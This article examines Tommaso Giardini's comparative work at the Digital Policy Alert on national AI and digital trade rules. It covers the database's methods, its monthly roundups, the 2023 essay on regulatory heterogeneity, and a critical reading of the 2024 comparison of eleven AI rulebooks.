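# Tommaso Giardini on comparing national AI rulebooks

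## Tommaso Giardini and the Digital Policy Alert

Tommaso Giardini is a digital policy analyst who compares the rules that different countries write for artificial intelligence. He has done most of this work at the Digital Policy Alert (DPA), a public database of laws, proposals, orders and investigations affecting the digital economy. He co-authored nearly all of it, most often with Johannes Fritz, who directs the project. The two worry that governments with similar aims are writing rules different enough to split the global digital market, which they call fragmentation.

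Giardini holds a master's degree in law and economics from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, where he co-founded a student law clinic. He has presented his work to the World Trade Organization and the United Nations, according to ProMarket's author page, *Tommaso Giardini*. He gave one such talk, *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert* (Giardini, 2025), at a research meeting of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, in Geneva on 7 July 2025. The cover page calls him "Dr." and places him at the University of Zurich. His connection to the university is looser than this implies, since its Digital Society Initiative (DSI) names him as a member in *The Digital Policy Alert*, but his DSI profile, *Tommaso Giardini*, gives his workplace as the DPA and its parent foundation. That profile and the ProMarket page both list the master's degree and no doctorate, so the "Dr." may be a mistake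 or may be newer than the profiles.

Giardini was already Associate Director of the DPA in May 2023, when *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination* (Evenett, Fritz and Giardini, 2023) set out how differing national rules can put firms off trading across borders. The DPA's undated staff page, *Our Story*, lists him under the same title.

### A trade foundation that tracks digital rules

The DPA belongs to the St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade, a non-profit foundation under Swiss law. Its founders were the trade economist Simon Evenett, the University of St. Gallen and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation, who set it up on 25 November 2020 according to a release from the University of St.Gallen (2020), *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade Alert*. (Evenett and Fritz (2022), in *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, give November 2021, but they also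 have the foundation taking over another project in January 2021, so the earlier date must be right.)

That other project was the Global Trade Alert, which has logged tariffs, subsidies, export bans and similar measures since June 2009. It grew out of a fear that governments would respond to the financial crisis with protectionism. The leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, had promised not to, and Evenett's team wanted to check independently whether they kept that promise.

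Monitoring digital rules in this way makes sense if a privacy law or content rule can keep a foreign firm out of a market much as a tariff can. Evenett and Fritz also saw a gap in the evidence. The International Monetary Fund collects data on monetary and fiscal policy, but no official body had a global mandate to record digital policy, and the last broad inventory dated from 2018. Officials who cannot see what other countries have done tend to design rules in isolation. The DPA opened in April 2021 to fill the gap.

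According to the World Economic Forum's *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade*, the Endowment promotes "undistorted, cross-border economic activity in all its forms". The Hinrich Foundation, which helped commission the 2022 report, went further in its foreword and described itself as "rallying against increasing regulation in the digital domain". Evenett and Fritz were more careful and wrote that they did not question governments' right to regulate. This background helps explain why the Endowment set out to measure differences between national rules rather than, for example, gaps in the protection they offer. It does not make the database's entries wrong, and anyone can check an entry against its official source.

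### How the database records a rule

An entry starts from an official source such as a statute, a court decision or a ministry's announcement. Analysts then classify it using what Fritz and Giardini (2025), in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*, call a two-pronged taxonomy. One set of tags identifies the authority that acted, and the other identifies the policy area (such as competition or data governance), the policy instrument and the economic activity that the rule targets. The analysts also record the stage the measure has reached, from proposal through adoption to possible repeal. Every entry passes a two-step review before publication.

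For example, Digital Policy Alert's entry on Vietnam's AI law, *Law on Artificial Intelligence including design requirements for high-risk AI systems*, cites an announcement by the country's Ministry of Science and Technology. It files the law under "design and testing standards", with "design requirement" as the instrument and AI development as the regulated activity, and lists human oversight, safety and transparency as the concerns behind it. The classification fits because the law requires providers to build their systems so that people can recognise AI-generated output, and to mark synthetic audio, images and video.

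The timeline lists seven dated events under a single policy change. The ministry opened a public consultation on 29 September 2025 and closed it on 20 October. The bill reached the National Assembly on 27 November, the Assembly adopted it on 10 December, and the law entered into force on 1 March 2026. Compliance deadlines for high-risk systems follow in March and September 2027.

Readers cannot inspect the two review steps, but they can follow the link and check the record against its source. For the Vietnamese law's entry into force, the link leads to the ministry's news report of the Assembly's vote. The report is good evidence that the law passed, but it is less useful to someone who needs the exact wording of a duty.

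Digital Policy Alert classifies bills the same way as laws. Its entry on a Chilean AI bill, *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems, including design requirements*, has the same policy area and instrument as the Vietnamese law, and only its stage, "under deliberation", shows that it is a proposal. Future dates can also change. The entry on the EU's AI Act, *Implemented AI Act including design requirement for Annex III "high-risk AI systems"*, lists 2 August 2026 as the date the duties for one class of high-risk systems take effect. EU lawmakers have since postponed them, and the Digital Policy Alert timeline for the same requirements now gives 2 December 2027. Anyone who downloaded the data early and never refreshed it would have the wrong year.

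### What the counts can and cannot show

The database has grown quickly. By June 2022 it held more than 1,700 regulatory or policy changes, all dating from January 2020 or later. For 2020 to 2022 it recorded over 2,500 developments, and in July 2025 Giardini said in Geneva that it had recently passed 10,000 interventions. It first covered the G20, the EU's member states and Switzerland. By mid-2025 it had added six Southeast Asian and eight African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, put coverage in October 2026 at over 60 jurisdictions.

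The rise in these totals doesn't measure only the growth of digital regulation, because part of it comes from adding countries and the unit of counting varies. The DPA's texts use the terms changes, developments and interventions, while the database distinguishes a policy change from the events that advance it. One search result in Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* came to "17 events advancing 4 policy or regulatory changes", so counting events gives a figure more than four times as high as counting changes. The gap is wider for the design requirements of the EU's AI Act, which are recorded as one change with 14 events, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to a date in August 2028. That record covers only the design requirements, so the act's other duties presumably have separate records.

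Evenett and Fritz counted 71 regulatory developments in the first quarter of 2020 and 217 in the first quarter of 2022, and concluded from this early data that state intervention was accelerating. They are probably right about the direction, but the size of the increase is less certain. The DPA opened only in April 2021, so its staff must have reconstructed at least some of 2020 afterwards, when a minor bill is easier to miss. Evenett and Fritz's breakdown by stage is more informative than the total, and shows that 55 percent of the 1,731 steps they studied had already turned into state action and 41 percent were still pending.

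It is harder to account for how much each entry matters, because a consultation and a binding law each add one entry. According to Buza and Giardini's (2026) roundup for February 2026, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had 21 new bills on online platforms and content before it that month, on subjects from age limits for social media to videos of animal abuse. In the same month, India brought into force rules that cut the time platforms have to obey a takedown direction from 36 hours to three. A simple tally puts Brazil far ahead, but the Indian rules matter to platform companies at once, while many of the Brazilian bills may never come to a vote. In his Geneva slides, Giardini himself ranked "active countries" in consumer protection and competition by number of entries. Such a ranking shows where officials and legislators are busy, but not how strict the rules are, whether anyone enforces them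 or what they cost.

*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, June 2024) reported over 600 regulatory developments aimed at AI providers since January 2023. A companion article from the Digital Policy Alert, updated the same week, gives over 600 AI regulation and enforcement developments since January 2021. The first count implies about 33 developments a month, the second about 14. They could both be true if the first covers only developments aimed at AI providers and the second covers AI regulation and enforcement in general. But there is no explanation of the difference in either text, and an error in one of the dates is at least as likely, so the two counts don't give a reliable monthly pace of AI rulemaking.

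The database works much better for narrower questions. A user can find out in minutes whether a given government has proposed a labelling duty for synthetic video, how far the proposal has got and which ministry published it, and can verify the answer.

### The monthly roundups

Giardini and his colleague Maria Buza wrote a monthly article for the website Tech Policy Press, based on the database and meant for readers who don't use it. The Digital Policy Alert describes the series as a way to inform decision-makers in the United States about the other G20 countries, so the series barely covers American policy. Each edition covers content moderation, AI, competition and data governance, and links every finding to its entry in the database.

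The AI section of the February 2026 edition begins with international news and then goes region by region. Ninety-one countries and international organisations had endorsed a voluntary declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi, and 61 data protection authorities had issued a joint warning about AI-generated imagery. China's security framework for AI computing platforms came into force. In India, a bill proposed a national authority for AI in health care, with prison terms of up to seven years for serious violations that cause harm or death. Australia's regulator registered a code that requires radio broadcasters to disclose their use of AI.

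One story runs through several of the regions. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated sexual images of people without their consent, and authorities in four countries were responding with whatever powers they had:

- Ireland's data protection commission opened an investigation into X.
- Britain's communications regulator announced an audit of X and Grok under its online safety law, while the privacy regulator investigated the use of personal data to train Grok.
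- Indonesia restored access to Grok on conditions, after X made written commitments.
- In Brazil the data protection authority, federal prosecutors and the consumer agency jointly found X's corrective measures insufficient.

The roundup format is useful here because a reader who follows only one of these countries would see a local dispute and miss that the same conduct had become a privacy matter in one place and a question of market access in another. However, readers have to make the comparison themselves. Each item gets a sentence or two, with no assessment of which are likely to matter in a year.

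Giardini's name last appears on the May 2026 edition (Buza and Giardini, 2026). Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) wrote the June edition, and Buza and Taha wrote the October one. No edition explains the change. The bylines had varied before, with Buza, Vaithyanathan and Giardini (2025) sharing the August 2025 edition, and they are poor evidence of whether Giardini's job changed.

### AI rulebooks and the OECD AI Principles

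Giardini and Fritz compare what AI rulebooks require, which neither a tally nor a news digest does. They define a rulebook as any government text that sets out rules or guidance for AI, whether it is a binding law, a bill or a voluntary framework. This broad definition lets them compare an EU regulation with another country's guidelines, but it also mixes duties that a court can enforce with advice that a company may ignore. Because legal traditions use different names for much the same obligation, Fritz and Giardini (2024) propose a shared set of labels in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, which they justify with the saying about things that look, swim and quack like a duck.

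Their common reference point is the OECD AI Principles, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. By 2024, 47 governments had endorsed them. The principles set aims but don't specify how to meet them. A government that accepts transparency still has to decide whether developers must mark synthetic video, as Vietnam's law requires, give technical documents to a regulator, or do both, and on what terms.

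## 2023: How differing national rules can deter digital trade

Before Giardini compared AI rules, he worked with Evenett and Fritz on digital rules in general. In a short essay from May 2023, written mainly for international lawyers, Evenett and colleagues argued that governments can deter trade just by regulating the same thing in different ways, even if they treat no foreign firm unfairly.

The essay is about digital rules that divide the world market only because they differ between countries. It calls these differences regulatory heterogeneity, which arises when governments that haven't coordinated choose different ways to reach the same objective. Other rules divide the market by design, such as data localisation laws, which require firms to keep data inside the country. Such rules often discriminate against foreign firms, and trade lawyers have long had concepts and tools for dealing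 with them.

Evenett and colleagues consider identical rules everywhere too ambitious a solution and propose two intermediate goals. Regulatory coherence means that countries avoid inconsistent or conflicting requirements. Regulatory interoperability adds some form of mutual recognition between coherent rules, so that a firm can operate across borders without starting again in each country.

### A data breach in three countries

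One of the essay's examples is the duty to report a data breach, for which countries set different deadlines. Suppose a firm in Country A sells bookkeeping software there and in Countries B and C, and hackers copy its customer records. To use illustrative numbers, Country A gives the firm 72 hours to tell the regulator, Country B gives it 24, and Country C gives it 72 but also requires a letter to every customer. Each country applies its rule equally to local and foreign firms.

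The firm can obey all three by reporting everywhere within 24 hours and writing to its customers in C. But it needs staff on call at night and a lawyer in each country. If being ready for B's deadline costs $120,000 a year and the firm earns $90,000 a year there, it will leave B. A larger competitor that earns $5 million in B will pay the cost and stay, with one fewer rival.

Now suppose B requires the firm to send a letter to every affected customer worldwide within 24 hours, while C forbids letters until its police finish investigating. The firm can no longer obey both. Coherence would remove this conflict, but the deadlines might still differ, since the essay doesn't explain how large a difference must be to count as inconsistent. With interoperability, B would accept the report the firm had already filed in A. The cost of serving B might then fall to $10,000, and the firm would stay.

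### Three routes out of a market

Digital firms can leave a country more cheaply than traditional ones, so differing rules are more likely to drive them out or stop them from entering. Evenett and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

The first deterrent is the cost of compliance. British officials estimated that the Online Safety Bill's new duties on content moderation would cost the companies with the highest reach and risk 7.5 percent of turnover, and other platforms 1.9 percent. If several countries follow the British example, according to the essay, compliance costs become a barrier to entry, since only large firms may be able to afford them.

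The British figures are weak support for this claim. They show a heavier burden on the companies with the widest reach, and they measure the cost of one new law rather than the extra cost of differing laws. A platform could reuse much of its moderation system if ten countries copied the British law word for word, but it would have to redo more of the work for each country if they all defined illegal content differently. The essay gives no figure for that additional work, which is the only part of the cost caused by differences between the laws.

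Rules can also threaten a firm's business model. Competition authorities have capped the commissions that app stores take on payments, and privacy law restricts targeted advertising. In India, providers of virtual private networks, which hide users' internet traffic, announced that they would shut down their servers there because of new cybersecurity rules. However, the strictness of the Indian rules did the harm, and the difference between India and other countries explains only why the providers left one market and stayed in others. If every country adopted the Indian rules, national rules would no longer differ, but the providers would be worse off because they would have nowhere to go.

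The third route is uncertainty about what the law requires. The essay's best example is *Schrems II*, the 2020 case in which the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement that many firms used to send personal data to the United States. Meta warned that it might have to leave the European market, Microsoft began to build an "EU Data Boundary" to keep customers' data in Europe, and some traditional firms issued profit warnings. In July 2023, two months after the essay appeared, the European Commission approved a new arrangement, and Meta stayed. Meta's warning is therefore weaker evidence than Microsoft's project, which cost money with or without a new arrangement.

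### Why trade law misses the problem

When Evenett and colleagues wrote their essay, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had not agreed on any binding text specific to digital trade. They therefore focused mainly on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), because most of the digital economy consists of services.

GATS prohibits two kinds of discrimination. A government must treat similar services from all its trading partners alike, and in the sectors it has listed, it must treat foreign services no worse than domestic ones. It must also administer its rules reasonably and impartially, and it may not use certain market barriers, such as a cap on the number of suppliers.

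None of this helps the bookkeeping firm much. Country B's 24-hour deadline applies to everyone who does business there, and B enforces it fairly. The firm's problem is that B's deadline differs from A's, and no duty under GATS depends on how one country's rule compares with another's. The firm's government could try to argue that an identical rule hits foreigners harder, since GATS covers a rule's effect on the conditions of competition as well as its wording. But under a footnote to the same article, governments need not compensate for disadvantages that come from being foreign.

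A rule that breaches these duties may still be allowed, because the general exceptions in GATS cover aims such as protecting privacy. Evenett and colleagues think governments could realistically defend many differing rules this way, but they acknowledge that the WTO has no precedent on data protection and that earlier scholars reached mixed conclusions. The question was still open in March 2026, when the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* called such issues "hypothetical" for lack of litigation.

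Governments that wanted to move faster have negotiated digital trade agreements among themselves. Some of these agreements are chapters in a wider trade pact, such as the Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP). Others are separate treaties, such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), or additions to an existing pact, such as the digital rules agreed by Singapore and Australia. According to the essay, these agreements inherit both weaknesses of GATS. The CPTPP restates the duties against discrimination and widens the exceptions to its rules on data transfers and localisation to cover any "legitimate public policy objective". DEPA adopts the GATS exceptions.

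Another weakness of the agreements is their loose wording, which negotiators chose to make signing easier. It lets each government carry out the same commitment differently. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, which coded the provisions of 12 agreements concluded between 2019 and 2023, supports this description and finds that new commitments are typically soft law. Evenett and colleagues conclude that digital trade agreements have mainly succeeded in spreading shared norms and have done less to open markets.

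### Borrowing from the rules for goods

As a remedy, Evenett and colleagues propose duties for services similar to those in another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers product standards and the testing of goods. The agreement recognizes that governments have good reasons to regulate, but calls on them to build on international standards where these exist, consider the scientific and technical evidence and avoid unnecessary barriers. It also promotes mutual recognition.

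If an international standard gave firms 72 hours to report a breach, Country B would have to follow it or justify its 24-hour deadline. This requirement addresses the difference between A's and B's rules, which the duties against discrimination cannot do. But it depends on an agreed standard, and on many digital questions, such as which content should be illegal, governments disagree about the aim as well as the method, so the remedy suits breach reports much better than content moderation.

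For digital trade agreements, the essay recommends narrower, binding commitments, similar domestic implementation and mutual recognition between agreements. Otherwise, the agreements could create rival blocs. The essay also calls for the large trading powers to take part, because smaller countries that depend on trade have done most of the work so far.

### Do loosely worded commitments help trade?

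Evenett and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism and some examples, but they do not estimate how much trade differing rules prevent. The closest quantitative evidence concerns their doubts about loose wording. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a 2025 study by Sisto and van der Marel from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, compared binding and non-binding provisions in preferential trade agreements (PTAs), which give their members better terms than other countries get.

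The study found 537 AI-related provisions in 137 agreements, of which 40 percent were non-binding. It defines "AI-related" broadly, covering 22 types of provision, including customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection, data flows and intellectual property. Few of these are about AI as such. The study scored the depth of each pair of countries' provisions from 0 to 1. It then used a gravity model, a standard method for estimating how a policy changes trade between two countries, to see whether deeper provisions went with more trade in sectors where many firms use AI. The model allowed for each country's circumstances in each year and for each pair's lasting ties and long-run trend.

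For binding provisions, the coefficient on depth was 0.150 and the coefficient on having such an agreement was −0.026. Together they give about 13.2 percent more trade at full depth (exp(0.150 − 0.026) − 1), compared with 11.8 percent for non-binding provisions.

If these estimates are right, the essay separates spreading norms from opening markets too sharply. The breakdown by subject strengthens this point, since non-binding provisions on data flows had a significant positive effect and binding ones did not. This may be because, as Sisto and van der Marel suggest, countries prefer soft commitments where their rules are still far apart, and the cooperation that follows is useful anyway.

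But the evidence is fragile. Both headline results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and both lose significance when the model also includes depth in earlier or later years. A version of the model that pools all sectors gives stronger statistical results and a lower figure of about 8.5 percent for non-binding provisions. The trade data end in 2020, so the estimates can reflect little of the newest digital agreements. The study also did not measure whether countries that signed soft commitments made their rules more alike, which the essay doubted. Trade could have grown for another reason, for example because the commitments reassured investors.

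One of the study's control variables, which is closer to the essay's main claim, measures whether two countries follow the same broad model for regulating data: open, conditional or government-controlled. If differences deter trade, sharing a model should help. The estimated effect was negative, though only weakly significant. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that two of the three models impose high compliance costs even when both countries share them. This was a secondary check with very broad categories, so it doesn't refute the essay. It does suggest that how strict the rules are may matter as much as how much they differ, as with the Indian cybersecurity rules.

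### Trade talks up to late 2026

Some WTO members have since agreed on the text of an Agreement on Electronic Commerce. In March 2026, 66 members adopted interim arrangements for it at a ministerial conference in Cameroon, according to a joint press release in eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). These members account for about 70 percent of world trade. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) lists consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection among the subjects covered, along with a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

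The agreement, which now has 67 participants, remains outside the WTO's rules because adding it requires consensus. India and Pakistan questioned its status in July, and the United States said it is not a WTO agreement, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, a 2026 post on the Trade β Blog. In October the US also criticised the WTO's director-general for acting as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives ratifications, while the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). Switzerland's domestic consultation on the agreement is still open and closes on 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026).

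At the same conference, the full membership failed to renew a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The moratorium dated from 1998 and had lapsed once before, between 1999 and 2001, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) says many countries are unlikely to introduce such duties at once, because they are hard to apply in practice. Although the moratorium never dealt with differing rules, extending TBT-like obligations to services would need the consent of the same members who could not agree to prolong this much simpler promise. The General Council made no decision on the moratorium at a meeting in October, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. On 30 November the director-general told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations, according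 to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

Meanwhile, the United States has used the threat of tariffs to win digital commitments from one country at a time. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) examines the published deals. Seven ruled out digital services taxes, though usually only those that discriminate against American companies, and eight included commitments to free data flows. Ten supported making the moratorium permanent, but it lapsed four months later.

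Giardini also looked for domestic effects by comparing DPA entries for the eight months before and after a February 2025 US memorandum that targeted foreign digital rules. The total fell by only 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328, but new restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter and developments in direct taxation by more than half. He writes that he does not infer causality, but he opens by saying that the pressure "is having an effect". The counts alone can't establish that, especially as entries for the most recent months may still have been incomplete. Individual cases are more persuasive. For instance, Canada withdrew its 3 percent digital services tax in June 2025 to keep its talks with the US going.

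The deals mostly target discrimination, so they have the same limit that the 2023 essay found in GATS, although fewer restrictions could still mean fewer differences for firms to deal with. Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Its trade ministry then explained that the country would keep its 6 percent tax on digital services and apply it fairly. A few clauses come closer to interoperability. Switzerland and Liechtenstein said they intended to explore links between their privacy frameworks and the American one. Argentina agreed to recognise the United States as an adequate destination for personal data, although the recognition is one-way.

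Giardini and Vladislav Alifirov have since counted digital trade commitments more widely in *Why Digital Is Different*, a report for the Hinrich Foundation and the DPA. According to Bouwhuis in *Digital Trade*, they found 2,587 commitments in 163 agreements signed since 2001, more than half of them from the past four years. Only 12 provisions were specifically about AI. Most used non-binding language, and neither the EU nor the United States had accepted any in its trade agreements.

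## 2024: The comparison of eleven AI rulebooks

The 2023 essay explained how differing rules can deter trade, but it did not measure how much the rules of any group of countries differ. In 2024 Fritz and Giardini tried to do this for AI by comparing eleven rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. They published the results in short articles from 30 April onwards. Their main report, "The Anatomy of AI Rules", followed on 27 June, and studies of individual OECD principles came out in July.

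### Tagging the texts

The sample contained the EU's AI Act, three Chinese regulations, three American documents, and one AI bill each from Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea. The Chinese regulations cover generative AI, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes. The American documents were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency.

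In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) describe how they went through each text paragraph by paragraph and tagged every provision with the type of duty it contains. They call these types regulatory requirements, and examples include testing and content watermarking. The June report uses 74 of them, although the handbook refers to 80 "regulatory tools". Fritz and Giardini then matched each requirement to an OECD principle. For example, a duty to label synthetic images counts as watermarking, which counts towards transparency.

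CLaiRK, the DPA's set of online tools for reading the rulebooks, uses the same tags. A reader can pick a tag to highlight the relevant passages, or compare two rulebooks, with colours marking where corresponding passages differ. A chatbot retrieves passages from the legal texts before it answers and, according to Fritz and Giardini, cites its sources in detail. Digital Policy Alert's *Clairk Chat BETA* warns that the bot can make mistakes, so the citations are worth checking. The collection has since grown far beyond AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Explore Clairk's document collection* counts 797 documents, many of them trade agreements, but only 12 are open to readers who haven't registered.

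### Three layers of divergence

Governments stress different principles. Over 40 percent of the requirements in the EU's AI Act concern accountability, compared with over 30 percent in the American documents. China devotes over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, more than any other jurisdiction. Safety accounts for about 20 percent across the sample. Transparency varies more, with under 10 percent of requirements in the United States, 15 percent in China and the EU, and 25 percent in the other four countries, according to Giardini, Fischer and Fritz in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (2024). Inclusive growth comes last, with a high of slightly over 10 percent in the United States.

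The second layer is the requirements that governments choose for each principle. In *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) found that the seven jurisdictions applied their 74 requirements 744 times. Only three requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appear in only one or two.

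These requirements come from ten policy areas. Over half of the 744 applications belong to two of them, "regulatory compliance and transparency" and "design and testing standards". Others come from consumer protection, data governance, content moderation, competition, intellectual property and labour law. The principle on human rights and fairness alone draws on six areas. Anyone negotiating an international agreement on AI fairness may therefore need to involve privacy regulators, consumer agencies and platform regulators, which rarely work from the same laws.

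At the third layer, governments impose the same requirement but fill it with different details. Both China and the EU require watermarks, for instance, but not on the same content. (In their May article Fritz and Giardini drew the layers one step higher, as principles, policy areas and requirements. The June report folds policy areas into the second layer and makes the details the third.)

### China and the EU on fairness

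In an article for ProMarket, Fritz and Giardini trace fairness through all three layers. China devotes over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, compared with 15 percent in the EU. Both require non-discrimination and data protection, but China also requires content moderation, while the EU adds human oversight.

Even the non-discrimination duties differ. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans some practices, such as social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour. For high-risk systems, it requires firms to guard against bias in the training data and keep monitoring the risk of discrimination.

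A firm might offer two products in both China and the EU, a shopping app that recommends goods and a tool that screens job applicants. In China, it has to make sure the app doesn't discriminate on price. In the EU, where hiring tools count as high-risk, it has to check the screening tool's training data for bias. Work on one duty helps little with the other, which supports Fritz and Giardini's point. But a firm that sells only the shopping app would face only the Chinese duty, so a difference between two rulebooks doesn't always add costs for a company that operates in both places.

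The percentages in this example are less convincing than the details. Fritz and Giardini count content moderation towards fairness. In *AI compliance is a strategy problem* (2024), written for the Swiss business school IMD, Giardini said that providers in China must ensure that AI output adheres to government values. If such duties are part of China's 30 percent, the figure reflects political control of speech as well as concern for equal treatment. It is odd to count such duties towards an OECD principle now titled "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

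The example also leaves out EU law beyond the AI Act. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) analyse over 40 documents, including the EU's data protection regulation and its Digital Services Act, and note that platforms using AI to moderate content must comply with both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The EU therefore regulates online content, but mostly in a law outside the sample. A missing tag means the rulebook lacks a duty, but the country may still impose that duty elsewhere.

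### Same requirement, different duties

The July studies look at the third layer more closely. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) distinguishes between labels on AI output, duties to publish information, and rights to request it. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Giardini and colleagues describe how the rulebooks differ on each.

China generally requires providers to watermark AI-generated content without impeding the user's view of it. Its rules on the label's visibility and position are stricter when the content might confuse the public. The EU requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must also disclose this. Biden's order only called for a report and guidance on labelling from officials.

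A provider could satisfy both China and the EU by adding a visible label and a machine-readable mark. Adding both costs more than adding only one, but the duties don't conflict. In the 2023 essay's terms, the duties are heterogeneous but could still be coherent.

Governments also disagree about when people should be told that they are dealing with AI. Brazil's bill requires disclosure for any system that interacts with people, while South Korea's requires it only for high-risk systems. China applies the duty to recommendation algorithms. The EU applies it to high-risk systems and any others that interact with people, with exceptions such as criminal investigations and cases where the use of AI is obvious.

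All eleven rulebooks require the disclosure of technical documentation, meaning some public information on how AI systems work, but the scope and detail vary. Brazil's bill covers every system but requires little detail and sets no format. The EU covers only high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but it lists the information that firms must provide and makes them enter it in a public registry. Fritz and Giardini found only three requirements in all the rulebooks, and because this is one of them, the rulebooks have even less in common than that count suggests.

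In *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) compare five safety requirements: system safety, data security, testing, outright prohibition, and registration, authorisation or licensing. They start from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a rare agreement between China, the EU and the United States, and find that national rules still diverge, even among governments that impose the same requirement. Giardini's other work includes examples of two of the five. China makes providers register their systems through the government's "algorithm filing" system, and the EU prohibits systems whose risks it considers unacceptable.

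The five do not include risk assessment, although many readers would expect it under safety. It is missing because of a decision by the OECD, which also shows a weakness in the percentages.

### What the percentages measure

In May 2024 the OECD updated its principles and moved the provisions on traceability and risk management from safety to accountability. Giardini and Fritz (2024) adjusted their matching in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*. They moved the requirements on assessing, disclosing, managing, monitoring and notifying risks to accountability, and assigned data security and incident notification to safety.

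Accountability's share of all requirements rose by 8 percentage points to 32 percent, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States. Safety's share fell by 7 points overall and by 19 in Canada. These shifts came entirely from the new matching, with no change in what any government required. If safety's share is now about 20 percent, it was about 27 percent under the old principles, probably ahead of accountability's 24 percent. The June report's finding that governments focus mainly on accountability and fairness therefore depends on which principle the OECD places risk management under.

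The total of 744 raises a different problem. With 74 requirements and seven jurisdictions there are only 518 possible pairs, so Fritz and Giardini must have counted some requirements several times in the same jurisdiction. China and the United States have three rulebooks each, which explains some of the excess but not all of it:

- Three requirements appear in every jurisdiction, so they could appear in all 11 rulebooks.
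- At least 25 requirements (just over a third of 74) appear in no more than two jurisdictions, and so in no more than six rulebooks.
- The other 46 are absent from at least one jurisdiction, so they could appear in 10 rulebooks at most.

This gives a maximum of 3 × 11 + 25 × 6 + 46 × 10 = 643. At least 101 of the 744 applications must therefore be repeats within individual rulebooks. Fritz and Giardini tagged the texts paragraph by paragraph, so they most likely counted tagged passages.

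If so, a share of requirements measures how much of a text deals with a subject, which depends partly on drafting style. A one-sentence ban on a product counts once, while eight paragraphs on how to file a form may count eight times, although the ban costs the seller far more. The share also doesn't show how many provisions a rulebook has on a subject, because rulebooks differ in length. Suppose the EU's act had 200 tagged passages and China's regulations had 90. The EU's 15 percent for fairness would be 30 passages and China's 30 percent would be 27, so the EU would have more fairness provisions despite its lower share.

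The finding that over a third of requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions has a similar weakness, because it depends on how finely the classification divides the duties. Fritz and Giardini list risk assessment, risk management and risk monitoring as separate requirements. If they had merged them, more countries would have shared the combined requirement, and divergence would have looked smaller. The fraction therefore can't measure how fragmented the world's AI rules are. A coarser classification wouldn't necessarily be better, though, since firms have to deal with the finer differences.

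The broad definition of a rulebook adds to the problem, because a clause in the NIST framework counts as much as one in a Chinese regulation. When the June report appeared, only the three Chinese regulations were in force and binding on firms. The EU did not publish its AI Act until July. The four bills could still change or fail, and the three American documents imposed no direct obligations on firms, as Giardini and colleagues acknowledge.

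None of these objections affects the detailed comparisons much, because a reader can check the text of Brazil's bill, for example, to see whether it requires a particular piece of information.

### Comparing fewer texts on different questions

The taxonomy in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) covers the structure of each law rather than its individual duties. Its eleven metrics include whether the text has become law, who enforces it, what sanctions apply, how far the government consulted outsiders, and whether the rules target a technology or its uses. The research team developed the metrics through interviews with regulators and independent experts, and applied them to five texts that are also in the DPA's sample: the EU's AI Act, Biden's order, the Canadian and Brazilian bills, and China's regulation on generative AI.

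The taxonomy excludes voluntary guidelines because people who mistake them for law may believe they have protections that don't exist. This is a fair criticism of any count that treats guidelines and laws alike. But the study's stated focus is exclusively on binding instruments, and two of its five texts were bills, so it doesn't fully follow its own rule.

The two projects also describe Biden's order differently. Giardini and colleagues say it created no direct obligations for firms. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* includes it as enforceable because developers of advanced models had to report how much computing power they used in training. Both descriptions are defensible, since the order instructed government agencies and the reporting duty reached developers through them. Dividing texts into binding and voluntary would have hidden this indirect route, so it would not have solved the DPA's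 problem alone.

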